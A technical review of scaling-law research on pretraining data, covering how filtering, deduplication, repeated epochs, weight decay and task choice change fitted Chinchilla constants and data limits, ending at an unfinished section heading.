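The team started with about 3 trillion tokens of English web pages and made 23 datasets. They made 14 by removing offensive pages, badly formatted pages or duplicates, or by selecting pages based on sentence length or PageRank, a score based on the links to a page. For the other nine, they had a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrite pages as encyclopedia-style articles, question-and-answer pairs or textbook chapters, and used the rewritten text alone or mixed with ordinary web text. They trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters,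 and fitted the Chinchilla equation separately for each dataset. No model was trained on the same text twice. To compare the datasets fairly, they measured loss on outside texts such as books, court opinions and Wikipedia.

The next table follows one series of filters, each applied on top of the last.

| Dataset | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter only | 0.351 | 0.254 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.434 | 0.198 |
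| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.410 | 0.195 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.350 | 0.209 |

After filtering removed the offensive pages, doubling the parameters reduced the model-size term by 26% instead of 22%, but doubling the data reduced the data term by only 13% instead of 16%. The filter increased the benefit of larger models and reduced the benefit of extra data. A single multiplier on D, the amount of data, can't produce both effects.

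The theory of Bahri and colleagues doesn't explain these changes well. It predicts larger exponents when the data vary along fewer dimensions, and removing garbled text should reduce the number of dimensions. But in the table, both exponents fell slightly after the badly formatted pages were removed. Ardalani and colleagues also tried to explain the exponents by how much more often common tokens appear than rare ones in each dataset, but found a correlation of only −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

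Some of the differences in the fitted constants may come from the fitting. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α, and 0.96 between B and β. As in the refits of the Chinchilla runs, correlations like these can arise without any real difference in the data. To check, the team refitted the equation with a method that keeps E near a theoretical estimate. The constants still differed between datasets in a consistent way across the test texts. This is good evidence that filtering changes the exponents, but not that the particular values are accurate.

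The ranking of the datasets also depends on the test text. When the team ranked the filtered datasets by a given constant, the rankings from different test texts had average correlations of only 0.32 to 0.46. For the rewritten datasets, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.91 for the four constants other than E.

### How far apart the recommendations are

The exponents also determine how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training tokens. With ten times as much compute, a developer using the first dataset in the table should make the model about 2.6 times as large and use 3.8 times as many tokens. For the dataset without offensive pages, the factors are 2.1 and 4.9.

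These differences add up over many tenfold increases in compute. Ardalani and colleagues extended the fits to the compute used to train Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. At that scale, the best model size differed between datasets by up to 14 times, the best number of tokens by up to 13 times, and the ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182 times. The ratio differs most because, with compute fixed, a model 14 times smaller can train on about 14 times more tokens, which raises the ratio by a factor of roughly 14 squared.

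Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The filtered-data runs had at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecast extrapolates to about 20,000 times their compute. Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder extrapolated to only 200 times the compute of its largest small run. Even for the Chinchilla data alone, the best ratio of tokens to parameters at a similar scale is uncertain by a factor of ten. The 182-fold spread is a reason not to assume that 20 tokens per parameter suits every dataset, but it is a poor guide to the right ratio for any of them.

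### Rankings that reverse with scale

Ardalani and colleagues found that the loss curves of different datasets often cross, so the best dataset for small models may not be the best for large ones. The question-and-answer datasets are an example. The losses and limits below are calculated from the constants printed with the team's curves. The first column of losses is for a scale near the largest runs on this kind of data, and the second is for Llama 3.1's compute with the best split between parameters and tokens.

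| Training text | Loss at 3B parameters, 200B tokens | Loss at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Data limit at 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3.25 | 1.79 | 530 billion |
| One-third question-and-answer | 2.79 | 1.65 | 280 billion |
| Two-thirds question-and-answer | 2.58 | 1.70 | 990 billion |
| Question-and-answer only | 2.75 | 1.68 | 790 billion |

The two-thirds mix is clearly best at the smaller scale but falls to third at the larger one. Its model-size and data terms are the smallest of the four, but its floor, E, is 1.53, compared with 1.41 for the one-third mix. At very large scale, the floor makes up most of the loss. The top three mixes are within 0.05 of each other at the larger scale. Rounding in the printed constants could produce a difference of about that size, so their order is uncertain. All three are still much better than plain web text.

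Again, improving the text can either lower or raise the data limit. In Subramanyam and colleagues' equation, better text always lowers it. In these experiments, rewriting a third of the text lowers the limit from 530 to 280 billion tokens, but rewriting two-thirds raises it to 990 billion, even though both mixes give a lower loss than web text. Rounding could change each limit by about a third, which is too little to remove the difference. A developer who changes the dataset therefore has to estimate the limit again.

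The data limit grows as N^(α/β), where α and β are fitted exponents. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on written descriptions of molecules. They propose treating α/β as a sign of possible limitations in the training data. Ardalani and colleagues' results suggest caution in applying this idea to text, because the fitted exponents also depend on the test text and on how well the runs determine the loss floor.

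The best dataset can also depend on which resource is scarce. A dataset with a large α and a small β suits a developer who can train a larger model but can't get more text. Ardalani and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to each candidate dataset instead of comparing them all at one small size. They don't report how often the simpler comparison would have picked the wrong dataset, so it's unclear when the extra runs are worthwhile.

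### The claimed saving from deduplication

According to the study, removing exact duplicates cut the dataset to 83% of its size but made training 100 times more compute-efficient. Also removing near-duplicates, at the loosest similarity threshold, reportedly made training need 10 times less compute than with exact deduplication and 300 times less than with no deduplication. The total is 300 rather than 1,000 (100 times 10) because the curves have different slopes and floors, so the saving depends on the loss at which one compares them.

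Much of the 100-fold saving comes from the fitted floors, E, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 in the five filtered datasets that the team compared most closely. Below are the values for the two datasets behind the deduplication claim at Llama 3.1's compute, again calculated from the printed constants.

| | Before deduplication | After exact deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Loss above the floor | 1.69 | 1.55 |
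| Total loss | 2.19 | 1.60 |

The floors account for 0.45 of the difference of about 0.58 in total loss. If the floors were equal, the model trained without deduplication would only need to lower its loss above the floor from 1.69 to 1.55. That loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.119, so the reduction would take about twice the compute, not 100 times. Because the printed exponents are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from no extra compute to nearly five times as much.

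The floors are doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, the floor E should roughly equal the unpredictability of the test text plus a penalty for the mismatch between the training and test text. Deduplication might reduce the mismatch, but it can't make the test text more predictable. A floor of 0.05 would mean that an ideal model could predict the test text almost perfectly, whereas the refitted Chinchilla floor is 1.82.

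Ardalani and colleagues recognise this problem and count a fit as failed if its floor, E, is below 0.1. By that measure, fits failed for 59% of their 299 combinations of training and test text. The failure rate was 82% for fits with fewer than 30 runs and 26% for those with more than 45. Even when the training and test text matched, the fit gave a usable floor only if it included models of at least 2 billion parameters and datasets of at least 5 billion tokens. Their improved fitting method reduced the failure rate to 3.3%, but the deduplication claim is based on the standard method. The four question-and-answer fits, which used runs of up to 200 billion tokens, had more plausible floors of 1.41 to 1.53.

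Deduplication probably helps, because the curves are better with it even when the floors are equal, and a model learns less from a duplicate than from a new page. But the 100-fold saving is an extrapolation that depends on an implausible constant.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

In Ardalani and colleagues' experiments, rankings reversed even though no model saw a page twice. In practice, a strict filter often leaves too little text for the whole run, so the developer has to repeat that text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed how repetition changes which filter is best, although its experiments used models that learn to match images with captions, not language models.

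The researchers began with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. A popular filter keeps the roughly 10% of pairs whose caption best matches the image. They trained models on the filtered set and on the whole collection, and measured each model's average accuracy on 18 tasks.

| Pairs seen in training | Times each filtered pair is seen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | About 10 | Filtered set ahead by 7.5% |
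| 450 million | About 35 | Roughly equal |
| 640 million | About 50 | Whole collection ahead |

The best strictness for the filter also depended on the amount of training. In a training run of 32 million pairs, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million pairs, the order reversed.

Goyal and colleagues explain this with a half-life. They start from a power law for error, y = a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples seen and b is negative. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls, so b measures how useful the data are. Each time the model sees an example again, b moves closer to zero:

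b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

The half-life, τ, is the number of repeats after which an example has lost half its usefulness. If τ were 10, an example would be an eighth as useful after 30 repeats. By then, the model could easily learn more from a new example of lower quality. The team estimate b and τ separately for each quality level and combine them to predict the result of training on a mixture, so they don't have to train on every possible one.

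The crossover at 35 repeats won't transfer directly to language models. Image–caption models learn by comparing the examples within a batch, so a set twice as large gives four times as many comparisons. They also commonly train for 30 to 40 epochs, while language models rarely go beyond three or four. But text also loses value as it is repeated, so a developer who picks a strict filter in short experiments may find that the full run has to repeat the filtered text too many times.

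### Estimating quality from the text itself

Each method so far needs training runs, or at least a known corruption rate, to find out how good a dataset is. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, tried to calculate effective data from two properties of the text:

D_q = D × e^(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the size of the text after compression divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it gets a low score. Syntheticity measures how predictable the text is to a chat model, Llama 2 7B. It is the reciprocal of perplexity, and text written by language models usually scores high.

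The team trained over 200 models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on random web text, selected web text and paraphrases written by a language model. They then put D_q into an equation of the Chinchilla form that predicts average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks.

The fitted weight on diversity was −12.8, so less diverse text counted as better. Lowering the diversity score by 0.1 multiplies the effective data by 3.6. The weight on syntheticity was 0.64, so raising that score by 0.1 adds only about 7%. Taken literally, the formula would rate a file that repeats one sentence over and over very highly.

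The experiment's design probably explains the odd result. The paraphrases had the lowest diversity and the highest syntheticity of the three kinds of text, while the random web text had high diversity and low syntheticity. Because the two properties varied together, a fit can't reliably separate their effects. The team also chose the selected web text for its similarity to the eight benchmarks, so its advantage may come from that similarity rather than from either property. Models went over their data between about 9 and 48 times, so the results also include the effects of repetition.

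Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual accuracy, but they calculated it on the same runs they used to fit the formula. The correlation therefore shows that the formula can describe these models, but not that it would predict accuracy on a new dataset. They also found that the quality factor mattered most for models of up to 500 million parameters, and that as the quality factor rose, the number of tokens became the dominant influence.

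The value of data quality also depends on how the model is trained, so even a good measure of the text might not be enough. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared carefully chosen and random sets of images for training a classifier. With 50 images per category and ordinary labels, the best selection reached 38.1% accuracy and a random one reached 28.5%. When the labels were instead the full probabilities from an already trained "teacher" model for each version of an image, the same selections reached 59.2% and 58.1%. The teacher's probabilities carried so much information that the choice of images hardly mattered. Developers also train small language models on the outputs of larger ones, but the result may not carry over because these experiments covered only images.

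### Matching the training text to the task

A model's loss on general text can improve while the model gets worse at the task a developer cares about. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found this for translation in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on different mixes of English, German, French and Romanian web text. They then took copies from several stages of pre-training and fine-tuned them on translation examples to track how translation quality changed as the amount of pre-training text grew.

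They measured translation quality mainly with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the model's output also appear in a human translation. When the pre-training text suited the task, the score followed this law:

BLEU = (log(A × D_p^α))^β

D_p is the number of pre-training tokens, and A, α and β are constants unrelated to those in the Chinchilla equation. The team fitted these constants to the four models with the least pre-training and tested the forecast on the rest.

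To describe the match between text and task, they defined an alignment score from the shares of the source language (P_s) and target language (P_t) in the pre-training text:

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7 × P_s + 0.8 × P_t

An even mix of the two languages scores 1, and text in the source language alone scores 0.7. When the team fine-tuned on only a small part of the English-to-French translation data, the law held for some mixes but not for others.

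| Pre-training text | Alignment score | BLEU as pre-training text increased |
|---|---|---|
| Half English, half French | 1.0 | Rose steadily |
| French only | 0.8 | Rose steadily |
| English only | 0.7 | Stopped following the law, and sometimes fell |
| German only | 0 | Stopped following the law |
| Romanian only | 0 | Stopped following the law |

The loss on the translation task kept falling smoothly in all five cases. A two-step forecast based on that loss would have predicted that more English text would improve the translations, but the actual scores fluctuated or got worse. The choice of text for measuring loss was the problem in Lourie and colleagues' comparison of C4 and RedPajama, but not here, because Isik and colleagues measured loss on the translation task itself.

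The alignment score doesn't reliably predict whether BLEU will follow the law. In English-to-German translation, BLEU followed the law even after pre-training on French or Romanian alone, both of which have a score of 0. The score is based only on languages, and the team chose its weights by hand for translation. They note that there is no general measure of how well a dataset suits a task.

How much pre-training helps also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the full English-to-French dataset of 21 billion tokens gave almost the same BLEU score however much text was used for pre-training, and the score was little better than without pre-training. With only 42 million tokens of fine-tuning data, pre-training on a suitable mix helped a great deal.

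Isik and colleagues suggest using the law to test the data. A developer fine-tunes a few early checkpoints, records the task scores and tries to fit the law to them. If the scores rise and fall without a pattern, or later stop following the law, the data probably doesn't suit the task, and more of it may not help. The test can still miss a problem. When the pre-training data was only in English, the scores for French followed the law at first and stopped following it only after more pre-training.

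## Experiments that fix the supply of data and repeat it

A developer with too little suitable text can train on the same text more than once. To measure how much repetition helps, researchers fix the number of unique tokens, U, and vary the model's size and the number of passes over the data, called epochs. Training for up to about four epochs is often nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, but the limit depends on the model's size relative to its data and on the training recipe.

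### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4 for up to 1,500 epochs. In some experiments, they gave every model the same unique text and varied the model size and number of epochs. In others, they fixed the compute and varied the amount of unique text.

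An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. In models with 4.2 billion parameters, repeating the data for up to about four epochs also did not significantly change the average score on 19 language tasks.

To turn such results into a law, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what the previous pass taught. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as:

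D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is the effective data, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla equation. R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs, and R* is a constant with a fitted value of 15.4. When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*), which is 16.4 times the size of the dataset.

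The table applies the formula to 40 billion unique tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 40 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 80 billion | 79 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 160 billion | 149 billion | 85% |
| 8 | 320 billion | 265 billion | 66% |
| 16 | 640 billion | 423 billion | 39% |
| 40 | 1.6 trillion | 607 billion | 8% |
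| No limit | No limit | 656 billion | 0% |

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the data limit for a 7-billion-parameter model is 144 billion tokens. A developer with 40 billion unique tokens would pass that limit during the fourth epoch. With 8 billion unique tokens, the ceiling is 131 billion, which is below the limit, so the model would stay short of data however long it trained. These figures are rough because they combine constants from different datasets. They also leave out the second part of the law, which discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text.

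Muennighoff and colleagues tested other ways to deal with limited data. Replacing up to half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python code didn't lower the average score on the language tasks. They suggest that a developer could double the data with code and then train on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens. Removing duplicates left 21 billion tokens, and training on these for four epochs didn't improve the score. A stricter quality filter helped, even though the model trained on the remaining text for almost two epochs.

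### A law in which repetition does harm

Under the effective-data law, extra epochs can stop helping but can't make a model worse. But some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models did get worse with more epochs, including ones trained for 44 epochs, whose loss rose midway through training. The team left such outliers out of the fit because the formula couldn't describe them, and expected suitable regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) to prevent the problem.

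Lovelace and colleagues instead add the harm to the equation. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest form of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

Here D equals U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count in full towards the data term. The last term penalizes overfitting. It grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, and P sets its size. With one epoch, R is zero and the law is the ordinary Chinchilla equation.

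The next table gives the losses for a 500-million-parameter model trained on 500 million unique tokens, calculated from the published constants with P = 0.02305. The last column uses the effective-data formula, which Lovelace and colleagues refitted to the same runs.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Loss, penalty law | Loss, effective-data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
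| 2 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 2.83 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 3.01 | 2.77 |

Going from 8 to 16 epochs lowers the data term by 0.10 but raises the penalty by 0.18. The data term shrinks more slowly with each pass, while every repeat adds the same penalty, so the loss must eventually rise. Setting the two changes equal gives the best number of epochs:

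1 + R = [βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With 500 million unique tokens, further training makes a model worse after 7.5 epochs at 500 million parameters, 4.6 at 1 billion and 2.6 at 2.2 billion. The effective-data law has no such point because D′ never falls.

The penalty law accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. On Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs, including many they had left out, the penalty law accounted for 94% and the effective-data law for at most 87%. A longer version of the penalty law, with four constants, did better still. Its penalty grows as R to the power 1.7, so each repeat does more harm than the last. The penalty grows less steeply with N, and above a certain budget the best choice under the law is a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

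### Testing the recommendations

Lovelace and colleagues tested the laws by training the model each one recommended for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommended models were very different. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. The predicted losses are calculated from the constants of the four-constant penalty law.

| Law behind the choice | Parameters | Epochs | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Perplexity |
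|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 19.34 |
| Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 17.73 |

The penalty law predicted the order of the losses correctly and came within 0.04 of each, even though the model it recommended was about twice as large as any used in the fit. It also led to the best model in two tests with less compute. The advantage was small when the developer had half as much compute for the same text, with a perplexity of 18.48 against 18.65 and 18.95.

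The evidence on tasks is weaker. The 2.2-billion-parameter model averaged 1.34 bits per byte on 19 tasks, compared with 1.38 and 1.40 for the other two models. But when the team trained another configuration twice, it averaged 1.30 the first time and 1.36 the second, although its perplexity barely changed. The differences of 0.04 and 0.06 between the models could therefore be due to chance.

### Why the two papers disagree about model size

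Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending extra compute mainly on more epochs, and so training a smaller model than the Chinchilla equation suggests. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs, and they traced the difference to the constants in the earlier fit.

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted E, A, B, α and β to Hoffmann and colleagues' C4 runs, which used different software and text processing, and estimated only the two discounts from their own runs. Lovelace and colleagues found that these borrowed constants accounted for 71% of the variation in loss across the 29 runs with a single epoch, while constants fitted to those runs accounted for 99%.

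The poor starting equation distorted the discount on parameters. The parameter version of R* was 5.3 with the borrowed constants, so extra parameters quickly lost their value. Refitting the constants raised it to 3,294, which removes the discount almost entirely. For 25 billion unique tokens, this changes the recommended model size under the same effective-data law from smaller than Chinchilla's to larger.

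The refit doesn't overturn the earlier team's direct test. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the model they recommended had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal model and reached a lower loss. But the test compared only two models, and neither was the size calculated from the refitted law, so it can't show that smaller models are generally better.

Newer experiments suggest that the best split also depends on how much the developer has already repeated the text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training for one epoch on the same text, and with training on fresh text at equal compute. For 500 million unique tokens, under their fitted law, it is best to increase model size and epochs together, up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. That takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and within the range they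 tested, any further compute raises the loss.

Lovelace and colleagues' test used nearly eight times that budget. Their best model saw only 0.7 training tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's main experiments went no lower than five. A balanced increase can therefore make sense for the first few epochs, while a much larger budget favours adding parameters. Small departures from the best split raise the loss only slightly. Chai and Xiong found that ignoring the harm from repetition would raise it by at most 0.002 bits per byte, up to the point where more compute stops helping.

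### When four epochs are too many

Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models of 23 to 361 million parameters. The extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text, closely followed R × N/U, the same combination as in the simplest penalty law. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with one epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than the single epoch, a result the effective-data law can't produce.

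In these experiments, a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The value of later epochs depended heavily on the total number of training tokens per parameter. By eight epochs, repeated text had lost all its value on average at five tokens per parameter, but was still worth about 65% as much as fresh text at 300.

The effect of model size on the best number of epochs depends on whether the supply of unique text grows too. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to the parameters, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. A developer who finds the best number of epochs on a small model can reuse it for a larger one only if the unique text grows at the same rate as the parameters.

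The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. In models with 59 million parameters, the loss on GitHub code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum after 16 epochs, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Code is more predictable, so the model has less to learn from repeating it. The order of the repeats can matter even more. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset before starting again.

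Some of the harm from extra epochs is avoidable, because a developer can keep the best checkpoint and discard later ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) therefore models the lowest loss reached at any time during training. Its overfitting term depends on parameters and unique data but not on the number of epochs. The term still implies that, for each dataset, the lowest achievable loss rises once the model exceeds a certain size, even with unlimited compute. Across language, image and physics experiments, the law was the most accurate in 16 of 18 tests that used more compute or more data than the runs it was fitted to.

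### How weight decay changes the limit

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise particular texts. Its usual strength is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with other values and refitted the penalty law for each.

| Weight decay | Penalty constant (P) | Loss floor (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
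| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%. Under the refitted law, the best number of epochs for the 500-million-parameter model in the earlier example rises from 7.5 to 13. Switching to a more strictly filtered, educational set of web text changed P by only 5%. In these experiments, the training recipe affected tolerance to repetition far more than text quality did.

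Strong weight decay raises the floor on the loss. When the model sees each token only once, there is no overfitting to prevent, and strong weight decay gives a higher loss at every compute budget. It gives a lower loss than ordinary weight decay only after enough repetition. For 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted a crossover at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the two settings performed similarly there. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice with ordinary weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. With strong weight decay, it was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached 20.34.

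The recommendation to train larger models for fewer epochs therefore applies to a particular training recipe. With a recipe that resists overfitting better, a developer can gain more from repeating the same text.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed dataset

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but limited text. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary weight decay, the loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

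They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. After this tuning, the loss fell steadily with size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is in billions of parameters, and 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained on this text. The model size at which overfitting begins is partly a result of poor tuning. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so their penalty may overstate the harm that a careful developer would see.

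Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text and combining their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns different patterns. To compare recipes, the team calculated how much text the standard recipe would need to match each one's loss.

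| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The 3.17 comes from fitting a curve to the estimated limits of four other curves, so it is quite uncertain. Of the models the team trained, the best single model matched the standard recipe given 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five matched it given 3.75 times as much. The gains were similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens.

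An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, because every model in it has to process each request. The team reduced this computation by training a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Task scores also improved, with the best ensemble averaging 9% better than the best ordinary model on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

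In a separate test, the team continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models using 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Strong weight decay didn't help here, so the advice from training on a small general dataset may not carry over to later stages of training.

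### How much human-written text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text suitable for training at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If current trends continued, language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained them on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

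The 300 trillion tokens are effective data, already adjusted for the quality of the text and the value of repeating it, so multiplying by four epochs would count the repetition twice. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 700 times the compute used for Llama 3.1.

Kim and colleagues cite figures that web text grows by 3% a year and pre-training compute quadruples annually. At these rates, compute would grow 700-fold in less than five years, while the supply of text would hardly change. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the stock of text would be enough for a training run of only 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

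Developers can run short of data much sooner in a particular language or subject. Muennighoff and colleagues note that one filtered web collection has only about 100 million tokens each for languages such as Basque and Slovenian. In their experiments with that amount of text, the best model had 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the compute-optimal model trained for one pass. Its loss was less than half as high, but training it took about 7,000 times as much compute.

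### From one billion parameters to the frontier

Nobody has tested these laws near the scale of the largest models. Lovelace and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to 1 billion parameters, and their largest test used 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of Llama 3.1's compute. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter runs reached about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of Llama 3.1's compute.

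Laws that give similar predictions for small models can give very different ones when extrapolated that far. Suppose a model of Llama 3.1's size, 405 billion parameters, were trained for four epochs on 15.6 trillion unique tokens. With Lovelace and colleagues' constants for ordinary weight decay, the three extra epochs would lower the data term by 0.005. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty of 0.002, so repeating the text would help slightly. The four-constant version adds 0.045, so repetition would clearly hurt. Both versions fit the small runs well, and only much larger experiments could show which is more accurate.

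## Finding the data limit for a particular task

The data limits so far were calculated from loss, but a developer usually wants to know whether more text would raise the score on a particular test. A law that predicts a task score from N and D gives each task its own data limit, the point where increasing N or D by the same percentage improves the predicted score equally. The constants that the Apple team published for its direct law imply that the same 7-billion-parameter model can be short of data for one benchmark and too small for another.

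### A procedure in five steps

1. Train a grid of models. Use several sizes, and train each size on several amounts of text, so that some pairs of runs differ only in D and others only in N. If N and D always rise together, no fit can separate their effects.
2. Fit a law for the task. The Apple team's version is −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, where Q is the score after removing the effect of guessing. Leave out runs that score close to chance.
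3. Compare the gains. Calculate the score for the planned N and D, then again with N doubled and with D doubled. If doubling D helps more, data limit the model on this task. The limit itself is D = (βB/(αA))^(1/β) × N^(α/β), as for loss, but with the task's own constants.
4. Find an interval for the limit. Draw the same number of runs at random from the grid, allowing repeats, then refit the law and recalculate the limit. After a thousand such draws, the middle 90% of the results give a rough interval.
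5. Test the law on a run that the fit left out and that differs from another run only in its amount of data.

The runs in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* come close to such a grid. The Apple team trained models with 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters, using five token-to-parameter ratios from 10 to 160. Four of the runs cover two model sizes, each at about the same two token counts. The models with 3.57 billion parameters used 69.9 and 145.2 billion tokens, and those with 7.05 billion parameters used 72.6 and 136.9 billion.

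### One model on two benchmarks

One example is the 7.05-billion-parameter model trained on 72.6 billion tokens. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA of questions about everyday physical tasks. The figures below are calculated from the team's published constants, not measured.

| | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model-size term, A/N^α | 0.312 | 0.159 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.212 | 0.471 |
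| Accuracy from the equation | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Gain from doubling N | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Gain from doubling D | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Data limit at this size | 28 billion tokens | 188 billion tokens |

For ARC-Easy, the exponents are 0.375 for model size (α) and 0.381 for data (β). Multiplying each term by its exponent gives 0.117 for model size and 0.081 for data, so a larger model would help more. For PIQA, the exponents are 0.472 and 0.191, and the products are 0.075 and 0.090, so more text would help more. The model has about 2.6 times as many tokens as its limit for ARC-Easy, but it would need about 2.6 times as many as it has now to reach its limit for PIQA.

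Doubling the data still adds more points on ARC-Easy than on PIQA. The data limit comes from comparing two ways to improve the score on the same task, so it doesn't show which task would gain most from new text.

The same calculation for all twelve benchmarks gives six limits below 72.6 billion tokens and six above. The lower six include ARC-Challenge (35 billion) and SciQ (46 billion), and the higher six include GSM8K (139 billion) and HellaSwag (170 billion). The lowest limit is 8.5 billion for WebQS, a set of factual questions, and the highest is 4.8 trillion for LBPP, a programming test. The LBPP figure is not very reliable, because the equation predicts a score of only 7% for this model even with 136.9 billion tokens, and few of the runs scored high enough to show a clear trend.

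The limits also grow at different rates. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the limit for ARC-Easy but multiplies the limit for PIQA by 5.6. At 70 billion parameters, the PIQA limit would be 55 trillion tokens, about 40 times the limit from the refitted Chinchilla equation. A small error in an exponent greatly changes a limit extrapolated that far, so an analyst should report limits only for model sizes close to those in the grid.

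### How wide the interval might be

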